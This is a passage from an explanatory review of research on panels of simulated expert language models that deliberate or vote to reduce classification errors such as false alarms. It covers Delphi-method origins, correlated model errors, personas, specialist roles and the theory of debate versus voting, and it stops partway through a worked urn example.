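# Deliberation among simulated experts as a way to correct classification errors by language models

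## What is a panel of simulated experts, and which errors is it meant to correct?

A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can classify texts as well as write them. A user gives the model a written rule and an item, and the model returns a label, such as whether a post breaks a policy or whether a clinical note records a diagnosis. Models are attractive for this work because human labelling is slow, and expensive when it requires a doctor or a lawyer. In the simplest arrangement, a single pass, one model labels each item once and nobody reviews the result.

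A panel of simulated experts replaces that single judgement with several. Each member is a language model instructed to judge as a person with a stated profession or viewpoint, such as a nurse or a compliance officer. The members label the item separately, read each other's labels and reasons, and label it again. A fixed rule then combines their labels into one. The whole procedure is called deliberation. It is meant to let members catch mistakes that a single pass would miss, above all flagging items that should not be flagged.

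### Misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no classification has four possible outcomes: the model correctly flags an item, flags one it should not have (a false positive, or false alarm), fails to flag one it should have (a missed case), or correctly leaves one unflagged. Recall is the share of items that should be flagged that the model does flag. The false-positive rate is the share of negative items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that should have been flagged. False alarms affect both the false-positive rate and precision, but the two have different denominators, so when true cases are rare, a model can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

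Suppose a model works through 1,000 items, of which 100 are true cases, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other items | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The model finds nine in ten true cases, but only 90 of its 270 flags are correct, a precision of one third. Its accuracy, the share of all items it labels correctly, is 81%, lower than the 90% a program would score by never flagging anything.

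If $\theta$ is the share of true cases, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, precision equals $r\theta / (r\theta + f(1-\theta))$. If true cases fall to 10 in 1,000, the same model produces 9 correct flags and 198 false alarms, a precision of about 4%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that using the flagged share to estimate how common something is overstates the true share by a proportion of about $f/\theta - (1 - r + f)$. When 10% of items are true cases, the model flags 27%, an overstatement of 1.7 times the true share. As true cases get rarer, $f/\theta$ grows without limit, so the false-positive rate affects the estimate far more than recall does.

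Real systems make this kind of error. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model judged whether medical text supported a diagnosis, and human reviewers checked a sample of its verdicts. They found that 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were false alarms, 15 of them based on symptoms alone, and found no missed cases. An annotator then reviewed every positive label based only on symptoms and reversed 118 of 186 in the evaluation data and 890 of 1,084 on text that models had written. Fifty-one verdicts is a small sample, but the later review was much larger, and it points to a specific error, treating a symptom as a diagnosis, that a competent colleague could plausibly talk someone out of.

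Precision can vary widely between categories within a single system. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted reports of incidents involving language models into risk categories, and its classifier's precision ranged from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst. Three models had voted on each incident, so voting alone does not reliably prevent false alarms.

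Some false alarms are close calls. In content moderation, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, expert reviewers typically find that wrongly flagged items come close to violating the policy and are rarely harmless. Some models also make the opposite error, which a panel that specialises in clearing mistaken flags would not correct. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a test on Bengali social media, human annotators marked 46 items as hateful, and the models on average missed about 37 of them, defaulting to "no". They also missed three quarters of the sarcastic items.

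### How a panel reaches a label

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of the procedure, for labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine. Other designs mostly change individual steps.

A panel of simulated experts begins with role instructions. Tseng and colleagues told each model to work as an expert in the relevant field. Other panels give each member a different question. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) had models decide whether to comply with a workplace request, refuse it or escalate it. One member considered policy, another looked for hidden harm, and a third judged whether someone higher up had to approve. Members may differ only in their assigned roles. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) used the same underlying language model for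 every expert and wrote a randomly drawn nationality, education and field of work into each one's instructions.

Next comes the blind round, in which each member labels the item without seeing the others' labels. A check for agreement follows. If every member has chosen the same label, Tseng and colleagues accept it and move on to the next item. If not, the program compiles all the labels and reasons into a record, hands the record to every member, and asks each for a new label. In symbols, member $i$ produces in round $t$ the label

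$$y_i^{(t)} = M_i(x, g, \pi_i, D_{t-1}),$$

where $M_i$ is the base model, $x$ the item, $g$ the labelling rule, $\pi_i$ the role and $D_{t-1}$ the record of the round before, which is empty in the blind round. A discussion round is any later round, where the record is not empty.

Designs differ in what goes into that record. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried three versions. In the first, members speak in a fixed order, so the later ones respond to the earlier ones. In the second, all members speak at once, which removes the effect of order. In the third, they also speak at once, but an extra model condenses the round into a summary. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), where the members estimate risks rather than assign labels, uses a mediator that reports summary statistics and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing any view to a particular expert.

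A panel needs a rule for when to stop discussing. Tseng and colleagues allowed two discussion rounds, after which fewer than ten items remained in dispute. Bertolotti and Mari ran five rounds whether or not the experts agreed. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical distribution to the members' accuracy in each round and stopped once the distribution had barely changed for two consecutive rounds. After the discussion, the final decision is made by majority vote among the members, by consensus if there is one, or by a separate judge. In DiscernBench, a further model reads all the specialists' outputs and decides alone.

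The agreement check saves money, but it also determines which errors the panel can correct. If all members raise the same false alarm in the blind round, they don't discuss it and the false alarm stands. If they split on a yes-or-no label, at least one member already has the right answer, and the outcome depends on which members change their answers.

In this invented example, the procedure works as intended. The rule is to flag a clinical note only if it records that the patient has diabetes. The note reads: "Three weeks of thirst and frequent urination. Mother has type 2 diabetes. Fasting glucose ordered."

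| Member | Blind round | Discussion round |
|---|---|---|
| Endocrinologist | Flag. Thirst, frequent urination and a family history point to diabetes. | No flag. The symptoms fit, but the rule asks for a diagnosis on record and the glucose result isn't in. |
| General practitioner | Flag. The note names diabetes and the doctor is testing for it. | No flag. The diabetes in the note is the mother's. |
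| Medical records coder | No flag. The only recorded diagnosis belongs to the mother. | No flag. Neither colleague has pointed to a diagnosis of the patient. |

A majority vote on the blind round would have kept the false alarm, two to one. Discussion clears it because the other two experts can check the coder's reason against the note. But the coder might instead have deferred to the two physicians, and the panel would have agreed unanimously on the wrong answer. If a different note recorded an insulin renewal for diabetes but gave the disease only as an abbreviation, the coder's strictness might have prevailed, and the panel would have missed a true case.

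### Where the method comes from

The procedure is much older than language models. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes a way to get a reliable consensus from a group of experts through a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback between them. Dalkey and Helmer both worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had introduced the feedback step ten years earlier. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features: anonymous answers, several rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary as the group's answer. These were meant to let the experts exchange information while limiting the influence of dominant individuals, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform.

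In 1968, Dalkey had 14 groups of 11 to 30 students answer almanac-style questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate. Dalkey cautioned that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one member, but also at least as much misinformation, and that a bad procedure may collect the misinformation.

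The version for language models dates from 2023. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question, read the other copies' answers and revise, usually with three copies and two rounds. The copies had no assigned roles, and the tasks included arithmetic, chess and exam questions. A few months later, Chan and colleagues added role descriptions and used the group to judge the quality of texts, which is much closer to classification. Unlike the experts in Dalkey and Helmer's Delphi method, who were different people with different memories, the members of a modern panel may all be the same base model with different role descriptions.

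### What to compare a panel with

A panel differs from a single pass in several ways. It makes more calls to the model, gives each member another chance to think, pools several answers, sometimes mixes base models, and lets members read what the others wrote. Only the last of these is discussion, so researchers have to hold the others fixed before they can attribute an improvement to it. This requires a series of stepwise comparisons.

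| Arrangement | What happens | Error it can remove without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | One model labels once | None |
| Second look | The model reconsiders its label without seeing anyone else's | Slips that more thought would catch |
| Repeated sampling with a vote | One base model labels the item many times; the commonest label wins | Chance variation between runs |
| Vote across different base models | Different models label once or more; the commonest label wins | Mistakes peculiar to one model |
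| Discussion | Members see others' labels or reasons and label again | (The effect under test) |

The rungs are not strictly cumulative, and an experimenter can combine them, for example by giving every member a second look before the vote. A panel should be compared with a method that matches it in everything except the exchange between members. A panel of three different base models should therefore be compared with a vote among the same three models.

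ChatEval's main comparison is incomplete because its baseline was a single agent. With ChatGPT as the base model, two members in discussion agreed with human judgements on 60.0% of items, compared with 53.8% for the single agent. Discussion between two members as a whole therefore did better, but the comparison doesn't show whether two independent answers, or one answer and a second look, would have done as well.

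In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) show how much the measured benefit of debate can depend on the baseline. They tested 23 smaller open-weight models, comparing a debate among three members over three rounds with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model, so both methods generated nine answers per question. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on the three question sets where the models had room to improve. Compared with the nine-answer vote, debate had no advantage on two of those sets and did 2.3 points worse on the third, while using 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure usage). *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise attributes most of the gain from debate to the voting.

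A vote is not a sufficient control either, because people and models change their answers when someone asks them to think again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 exam questions. A single copy got 75.1% right, and a vote among five got 76.2%. On questions where the copies disagreed, each reconsidered alone before a second vote, which raised overall accuracy to 77.4%. Showing them each other's full reasoning instead also produced 77.4%, but used 57% more tokens. Without the test in which copies reconsidered alone, the whole 1.2-point gain over the first vote would have looked like a benefit of discussion.

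Discussion can still outperform a second look or a vote. In 2023, Du and colleagues found that debate scored 81.8% on arithmetic, against 72.1% for a second look and 69.0% for a vote. Hu and colleagues found that debate beat the vote for some models and tasks but not for others. Most of the questions in these studies have one checkable answer, unlike borderline labels. Tseng and colleagues come closest to the full set of comparisons on expert labelling. They tested a single pass, a second look, a vote over five sampled answers, a vote across three base models, and discussion among those three models. But they measured only accuracy, which does not separate false alarms from missed cases.

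Sheshanarayana and Magar add a control that is especially important for panels with divided roles. One model answers all three specialists' questions together before the final decision. If this works as well as the panel, the benefit came from the questions, and dividing them among several members was unnecessary.

### Counting what discussion changes

For false alarms the bookkeeping is simple:

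*False alarms after discussion = false alarms before − those cleared + those newly created.*

The "before" count has to come from the majority vote in the blind round, with the same members judging the same items. If it comes from a single pass, the sum mixes the effect of voting with the effect of discussion. True cases need a similar count, in which correct flags after discussion equal correct flags before it, minus those lost, plus those recovered.

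Suppose the blind vote on the same 1,000 items leaves 180 false alarms and 90 correct flags. During discussion, the panel clears 80 false alarms and creates 20, so 120 remain and the false-positive rate falls from 20% to 13.3%. The panel also withdraws 12 correct flags and recovers 2 missed cases, which leaves 80 correct flags. Precision rises from 33% to 40%, while recall falls from 90% to 80%. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how harmful a missed case is. Reporting only that the panel "cleared 80 false alarms" would omit the 20 new ones and the net loss of 10 correct flags.

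Hao and colleagues counted changes in the group's answers in this way. Compared with the blind vote, the second look corrected 130 wrong answers and made 75 right answers wrong, a net gain of 55. Compared with the second look, full discussion corrected 107 wrong answers and made 107 right answers wrong, for no net gain.

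## Do different expert roles give the members different errors?

A majority vote clears a false alarm only when most members did not raise it, so a vote helps only if members err on different items. Giving each member a different expert role in its instructions looks like an easy way to arrange that. The experiments so far suggest that roles can change members' errors a lot when they assign different checks, but change them little when they only put a new job title on the same task.

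### What a vote can correct

Take three members and an item that does not deserve the flag. Each member flags it with probability $e$, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two members flag the item, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do, so the probability of a false alarm is

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

If three members each have an independent 20% chance of raising the false alarm, their majority vote has a 10.4% chance. If each has a 60% chance, the vote has a 64.8% chance. With nine members, these figures become 2% and 73%. The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. As the number of independent voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is wrong more than half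 the time.

The same formula applies to true cases. If three independent members each find 90% of them, a majority vote finds 97.2%. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 100 true cases, their vote would produce about 97 correct flags and 94 false alarms. Precision would rise from 33% to 51% without the members reading each other's answers.

That is the best case. The 20% is an average, and some items are much harder than others. Suppose 720 of the 900 negative items are clear-cut and each member flags 10% of them, while the other 180 are borderline and each member flags 60% of them. Each member still raises 180 false alarms.

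| Negative items | Number | False alarms by one member | False alarms by a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 720 | 72 | 20 |
| Borderline | 180 | 108 | 117 |
| All | 900 | 180 | 137 |

The vote removes most of the false alarms on clear-cut items and adds a few on borderline ones. The overall rate falls to 15.2%, half the improvement that the simple formula predicted. A vote helps little where most false alarms are on borderline items, as reviewers report is the case in content moderation.

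### How many votes a panel really has

The three members in this example never consult each other. Their errors still coincide, because the same items mislead all of them. The usual measure of this is the correlation between two members' errors, written $\rho$. It is 0 when one member's errors give no clue to the other's, and 1 when both err on exactly the same items. If $n$ members have equal error rates and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

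$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single member's error. An average over $m$ independent members would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

In the example above, $\rho$ is 0.25, so the three members count as two independent ones. With $\rho = 0.44$, nine members count as 9/4.52, or about two. Adding more members can't raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/\rho$. The formula also doesn't account for how accurate the votes are. On items where members are usually wrong, extra independent votes make the result worse.

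Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, a test in which a model picks the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440 and the nine were worth 1.99 votes. Five models were enough to supply 1.96 votes on the sentence pairs, and the other four added only 0.22.

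In Kohli's simulation, nine independent models with the same individual error patterns reached about 94% accuracy by vote, but the actual vote reached only 72.0%. All nine models chose the same label for 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. Many of the shared errors were false alarms, which a vote cannot remove. On the pairs that all nine models got wrong, about half the mistakes were labeling a pair a contradiction when it wasn't, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions.

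Even moderate dependence between members should make such unanimous errors more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together on about 5 items in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between their underlying judgements, the figure rose to about 5 in 10,000.

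Kohli's results are somewhat less bleak for voting than the paper's title suggests. On sentence pairs, the vote matched the best member, at 71.8%, and beat the average member, at about 67.5%. On the other three datasets, the best member beat the vote by between 2.5 and 6.5 points. But a user needs labelled items to find out which member is best, so a user without them may reasonably prefer the vote. People's errors are also correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on the same kinds of items are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

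Kohli tested whether the correlation only reflects hard items, as in the invented example, by sorting the pairs according to how much the human annotators disagreed. This explained 6.8% of the gap between the predicted and the actual accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer sorting, so difficulty for people accounts for little of the gap. The correlation could still come from sentences that people find easy but that mislead every model, and a vote would fail on those too.

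The number of effective votes depends on the task and the models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 models on three tasks from the same collection and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), with ten models comparing pairs of answers, found an average correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten models equivalent to 3.51 effective votes. Anyone running a panel can compute its number from a few hundred labelled items.

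In a much larger survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a different measure, which was how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong answer. The average was 60% among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard of language models, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%, for legal questions. In that study, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

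On a yes-or-no label, this measure would always be 100%, since two members who are both wrong must have given the same answer. This makes errors harder to correct by vote in flagging than on a multiple-choice exam, where wrong votes can split among several options and let a minority of correct votes win. With only two labels, all the wrong votes go to the same one, so the panel depends entirely on its members making errors on different items.

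Choosing members from different companies diversifies their errors less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more in their errors when they shared a developer or a basic architecture, but also when they were accurate, whoever made them. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that errors coincided about as much between models without a common pre-training lineage as between models with one. A designer who wants members with different errors should probably choose them by their measured errors rather than by company.

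### Personas on the same evidence

If models from different companies make such similar mistakes, one model playing several roles would probably not make more varied ones. A persona describes who the member is supposed to be and contains no facts about the item. It can still change the label, most obviously by changing how much evidence the member needs before flagging.

*SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of whether solutions are correct, shows that assigned roles can cause errors in some models. Instructions to be lenient lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 10%, because the model began to accept wrong solutions that had plausible reasoning. Instructions to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's score by about 12%, because it began to doubt its correct verdicts. The best judges hardly changed. Qwen3-14B's scores varied by less than 0.1 percentage points across six personas.

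Members who differ only in strictness disagree, sometimes a lot, but a majority vote among three of them just reproduces the middle member's labels, errors included. Suppose the three members form the same impression $s(x)$ of how strongly item $x$ resembles a true case, and member $i$ flags the item if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $t_i$, with $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$. At least two members flag the item exactly when $s(x) \geq t_2$, which is the middle member's own rule. For the vote to correct errors, personas would have to change the order in which members rank items, so that an item that looks suspicious to one member looks harmless to another.

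*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested expert personas directly. Two human experts had separately labelled 825 tutor utterances from 14 sessions, choosing from a long list of moves such as giving a hint or asking for an explanation. They disagreed on 336 utterances and then settled on a consensus label for each. The records contain both the disagreements and their outcomes, which a simulated discussion can try to reproduce.

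In one experiment, He and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4o the labels that two experts had originally chosen for each of the 336 disputed utterances. The copies then argued for up to ten rounds. In one version, each copy also received a persona drawn from the corresponding expert's doctoral thesis. The debates reached the experts' consensus on 47.6% of the utterances with personas and 52.1% without them, counting unresolved debates (36 with personas, 38 without) as failures. If the experts had always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would have scored 50%. The experts may sometimes have chosen a third label, which would lower that figure, but the debates still recovered little of their reasoning, and there was no sign that the personas helped.

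In ordinary use, a simulated panel has no experts' labels to start from, so He and colleagues also had GPT-4o label all 825 utterances under each persona. One persona matched the consensus on 40.2% of the utterances and the other on 41.3%. They disagreed on just 110, about a third as many as the real experts had. The same debate procedure resolved 100 of the 110, and its result matched the consensus on 21.8% of them. Combining the debated labels with those the personas had agreed on from the start gave 41.3% overall, the same as the better persona alone.

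Most of the errors were on utterances that the personas never debated. The percentages imply that the two personas agreed on 715 utterances and were wrong on about 398 of them, compared with 86 errors on the utterances they disputed. Even if discussion had settled every dispute correctly, more than four fifths of the errors would have remained. This is the weakness of the agreement check described earlier, and the personas did little to reduce it here because they so rarely gave different answers.

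He and colleagues then compared personas with base models as sources of disagreement. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled the same utterances under each of the two personas and with none, which gives 12 sets of labels. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ the share that chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

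| What changed | What stayed the same | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Base model | About 0.68 to 0.90 |
| Base model | Persona | About 0.48 to 0.64 |

The two ranges don't overlap. Swapping the model changed the labels more than swapping the expert did, for every combination tested.

The debates used only GPT-4o, an older model, while the agreement comparison included newer ones. A stronger model might reach the experts' consensus through debate more often. The model's age is a less likely explanation for the finding about personas, since the newer models also gave similar labels across personas. However, kappa also counts agreement on correct labels, so high agreement doesn't necessarily mean that members make the same errors. A doctoral thesis may also say little about how its author would label a tutor's remark, so a persona built from actual labelling decisions might do better.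 Because personas changed the labels so little, He and colleagues instead used different base models to find disputed cases for human experts in their main study.

*Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with cruder personas that points the same way. It also used tutoring transcripts, with 579 segments and eight yes-or-no codes such as "greeting" or "guiding feedback". Two copies of a model labelled each segment and discussed it, and a third copy decided if they still disagreed. The paired copies had assertive, empathetic or neutral personas, either matching or mixed. The experiment also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Six small and medium-sized open models, run with 18 combinations of settings, produced more than 77,000 labelling decisions.

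In four of the six models, pairs with mixed personas were less likely to agree immediately than pairs with matching personas. But the pairing of personas had no significant effect in any model on how often the final label matched the human one. Higher temperature also delayed agreement in all six models, and it made the final labels slightly worse in two of them.

In five of the six models, the panel's labels after discussion matched the human labels less often than a single copy's did, with gaps from 0.1 points for Phi-3 to 3.9 points for Llama 3.2. With DeepSeek-R1, the panel did 0.1 points better. Borchers and colleagues also broke the results down into 432 comparisons by model, code and settings, and 70 showed a statistically reliable difference. The single copy did better in 65 of these and the panel in five, all from one model and one code. Borchers and colleagues closely read discussions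 from that same model and code. The model gave a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns, so there was often no argument for a persona to influence.

These accuracy figures reveal little about false alarms. On average, the human coders applied each code to only about 8% of segments, so a program that never assigned any code would match the human labels about 92% of the time, slightly more often than the best model did. Borchers and colleagues don't separate false alarms from missed cases, so a persona could have shifted the balance between them without changing the accuracy.

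Ferreira and colleagues come closest to explaining why personas fail. For each of 23 open models, they assembled teams of three personas, ranging from near-duplicates to personas as different as they could find, and had the teams debate. Near-duplicate personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three question sets, compared with debate without personas. More varied personas recovered a little of that loss. How different the personas were had no relation to how much the members' first answers differed, so the variety did not help by making members disagree. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing any role reduces a small model's capacity for the task. Their roles were odd (one was a Zen master who speaks in riddles), and playing a nurse or a lawyer might reduce it less. The loss was also smaller in stronger models. With the largest model, varied personas beat a vote among the same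 number of independent answers on two question sets, by 4 points and by 2. Ferreira and colleagues rightly call this an anecdote, but it is a reason to test today's best models before extending the result to them.

Their panels did better with a mix of base models than with a mix of personas. Some teams of weak and middling models scored at least ten points higher than their best member. A plain vote among the same models did as well or better, so the gain came from pooling different errors and did not require discussion. This seems to conflict with the result from Kohli's panel, where the vote barely matched the best member. Kohli used much stronger models, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar errors, which may explain part of the difference. If so, mixing models will help less as models improve. Mixed panels are also vulnerable to influences that reach every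 member. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) found this when six different models read the same misleading message before voting.

### Roles that check different things

Besides naming a profession, a role can tell a member to check one particular thing or give it a document that the others don't have. In the invented case of the diabetes note, one member could check whose illness the note describes, and another could check whether the patient's medication list includes insulin. Their errors would have different causes, which gives us more reason to expect the errors to fall on different items.

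A majority vote does not suit a panel whose members have different tasks, because only one member may have looked at the part that matters. If any one member can flag an item, a panel of $k$ independent members who each have a false-positive rate $f$ has a false-positive rate of $1-(1-f)^k$, so four specialists at 10% each would wrongly flag 34% of negative items. If all members must agree, the false-positive rate falls to $f^k$, but recall also falls, from $r$ to $r^k$, and four specialists who each recognise 90% of true cases would jointly flag only 66%. A panel with divided tasks therefore needs a further step to separate correct flags from false ones.

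*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of this kind to find errors in optimisation models, which are mathematical descriptions of planning problems, such as how to route deliveries at the lowest cost, and the code that solves them. One specialist checks whether the mathematics has the right goal, another whether it defines the right quantities, a third whether it follows the rules of the problem, and a fourth whether the code matches the mathematics. A coordinating model chooses which specialists to consult. A fixed procedure then merges duplicate findings, drops those that merely follow from a deeper error, and ranks the rest. The procedure can also return an empty report.

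On 484 models that human experts had certified as correct, a single pass raised at least one false alarm in 51.7% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the panel. The panel was not just more reluctant to report errors, because it also did better when Li and colleagues planted one known error in each of 1,266 other models. Its top finding named the exact type of error in 40.3% of them, compared with 33.9% for the single pass. On 6,292 models written by language models, where errors occurred naturally, the panel's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.52 to 0.62. This is the strongest result in favour of expert roles in this section.

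Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed one at a time. Without the final ranking and filtering, the share of correct models with a false alarm rose from 14.7% to 36.4%, so more than half of the improvement over the single pass depended on a step that comes after the specialists have finished. Without detailed instructions on what counts as an error and when to stay silent, the four specialists had little more than a title and an area of responsibility. They then named the exact planted error in only 22.8% of cases, well below the single pass by one generalist. Consulting all four specialists every time, instead of a chosen few, found slightly more of the planted errors but brought no overall benefit on naturally occurring ones, and it used about 50% more tokens.

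When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with another base model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, false alarms on correct models fell from 39.7% to 27.3%. The advantage in naming the exact planted error almost disappeared (36.9% against 36.8%). The reduction in false alarms therefore looks more robust than the improvement in diagnosis.

The single pass used the same catalogue of possible errors as the panel, but it made one call to the model instead of about six, and it lacked the specialists' detailed instructions and the final filter. There was no control like Sheshanarayana and Magar's, so it is quite possible that one model working through four good checklists, followed by a filter, would do as well as the panel.

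In a second example, from medicine, the roles change from case to case. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) had a model in the role of attending physician read a hospital note and pick three specialists for that patient, each with an instruction about which evidence to examine. A neurologist, for example, might be told to look closely at an unsteady gait and an artery missing from a scan. Without seeing the others' votes, each specialist votes to keep or reject each candidate diagnosis, or abstains. If those who vote agree and outnumber those who abstain, their verdict stands. If most abstain, the system uses the attending physician's first impression. If the specialists conflict, the attending physician reads their reasons and quoted evidence and decides.

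In an ordinary vote, an addiction specialist who must answer yes or no to a question about a narrowed neck artery can only guess, and members who share a base model will tend to guess alike. Letting members abstain keeps those guesses out of the count.

Lu and colleagues tested the panel on 2,000 hospital cases, each with a list of correct and incorrect candidate diagnoses. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over diagnoses.

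| Base model | Single pass | Vote with identical instructions | Fixed medical specialties | Specialists chosen per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 82.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 85.3 | 85.1 |

Choosing specialists for each case helped clearly with GPT-OSS-20B and modestly with Llama. With Gemma it did no better than fixed specialties, and a different design, in which one member criticises another's diagnosis, scored slightly higher than both, at 85.6. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the panel scored 91.3 and a single pass 90.0. The voting results are somewhat suspect because all calls ran at temperature zero, where members with identical instructions should give nearly identical answers, yet voting raised the score by seven points with Llama and lowered it by three with Gemma.

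On a subset of 200 cases, using three specialists instead of one raised precision from 62.4% to 67.5% and recall from 70.8% to 74.3%. Using more than three brought no further gain. The rise in both measures suggests that the extra specialists corrected real mistakes, since a panel that had only become stricter would have gained precision and lost recall, but the evidence is thin with so few cases. Lu and colleagues didn't separately test the choice of specialists, the right to abstain and the attending physician's final decision, so any of these could explain the gain.

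*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of roles, because it compares them with a vote of similar cost and gives every method the same packet of passages for each of 300 claims. In its "Tribunal", an advocate and a challenger propose quotations that bear on the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing who proposed it or for which side. A fixed rule turns the surviving quotations into a verdict or an abstention.

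With one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in every role, the Tribunal was right on 164 of 300 claims, compared with 186 for a single pass and 196 for a vote among five passes, each with the evidence in a different order. Comparing these totals is a little unfair to the Tribunal, which abstained on 132 claims and in practice could not return the verdict "conflicting evidence", the correct answer for 45 claims. When it did decide, it was right 78% of the time, against 75% for the single pass. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore also tested letting it overrule the single pass only where it reached a decision. This corrected 16 verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong, for a total of 195, one fewer than the vote. The elaborate roles thus gave about the same improvement as simple repetition, using similar resources.

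The separate jobs did not make the errors independent either. In an earlier trial with 100 claims, the Tribunal reached 50 verdicts. It got 22 of them wrong, and the single pass was also wrong on all 22. Pavlíček and colleagues suspected that this happened because the same model filled every role. In the larger study they tried an auditor from a different model family, but the Tribunal's errors still followed those of the single pass as closely as before.

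## In theory, when should discussion do better than a vote?

A majority vote keeps any false alarm that most members raise in the blind round. Discussion can correct this error but can also spread wrong labels, so it beats a vote only if members switch from wrong labels to right ones more often than the reverse. Several mathematical models describe when that should happen, and their conclusions differ mainly because of their different assumptions about how members respond to a colleague's answer.

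### Why discussion can change labels without improving them

Most of this theory starts from a theorem in *Debate or Vote*. In its model, a member has some degree of belief in each possible label and picks its answer at random in proportion to those beliefs. After reading everyone's answers, it adds the same amount to its belief in a label for each member, including itself, that chose that label.

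An urn of coloured balls behaves the same way. Take an item that doesn't deserve the flag, and let a white ball stand for "no flag", the right label, and a black ball for "flag". The urn holds 6 white balls and 4 black ones, so a member gives the right label 60% of the time. One member draws a ball, shows it, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. With probability 0.6 the urn now has 7 white balls out of 11 (63.6%), and with probability 0.4 it has 6 out of 11 (54.5%). On average the share of white balls is

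$$0.6 \times \tfrac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{6}{11} = 0.6.$$

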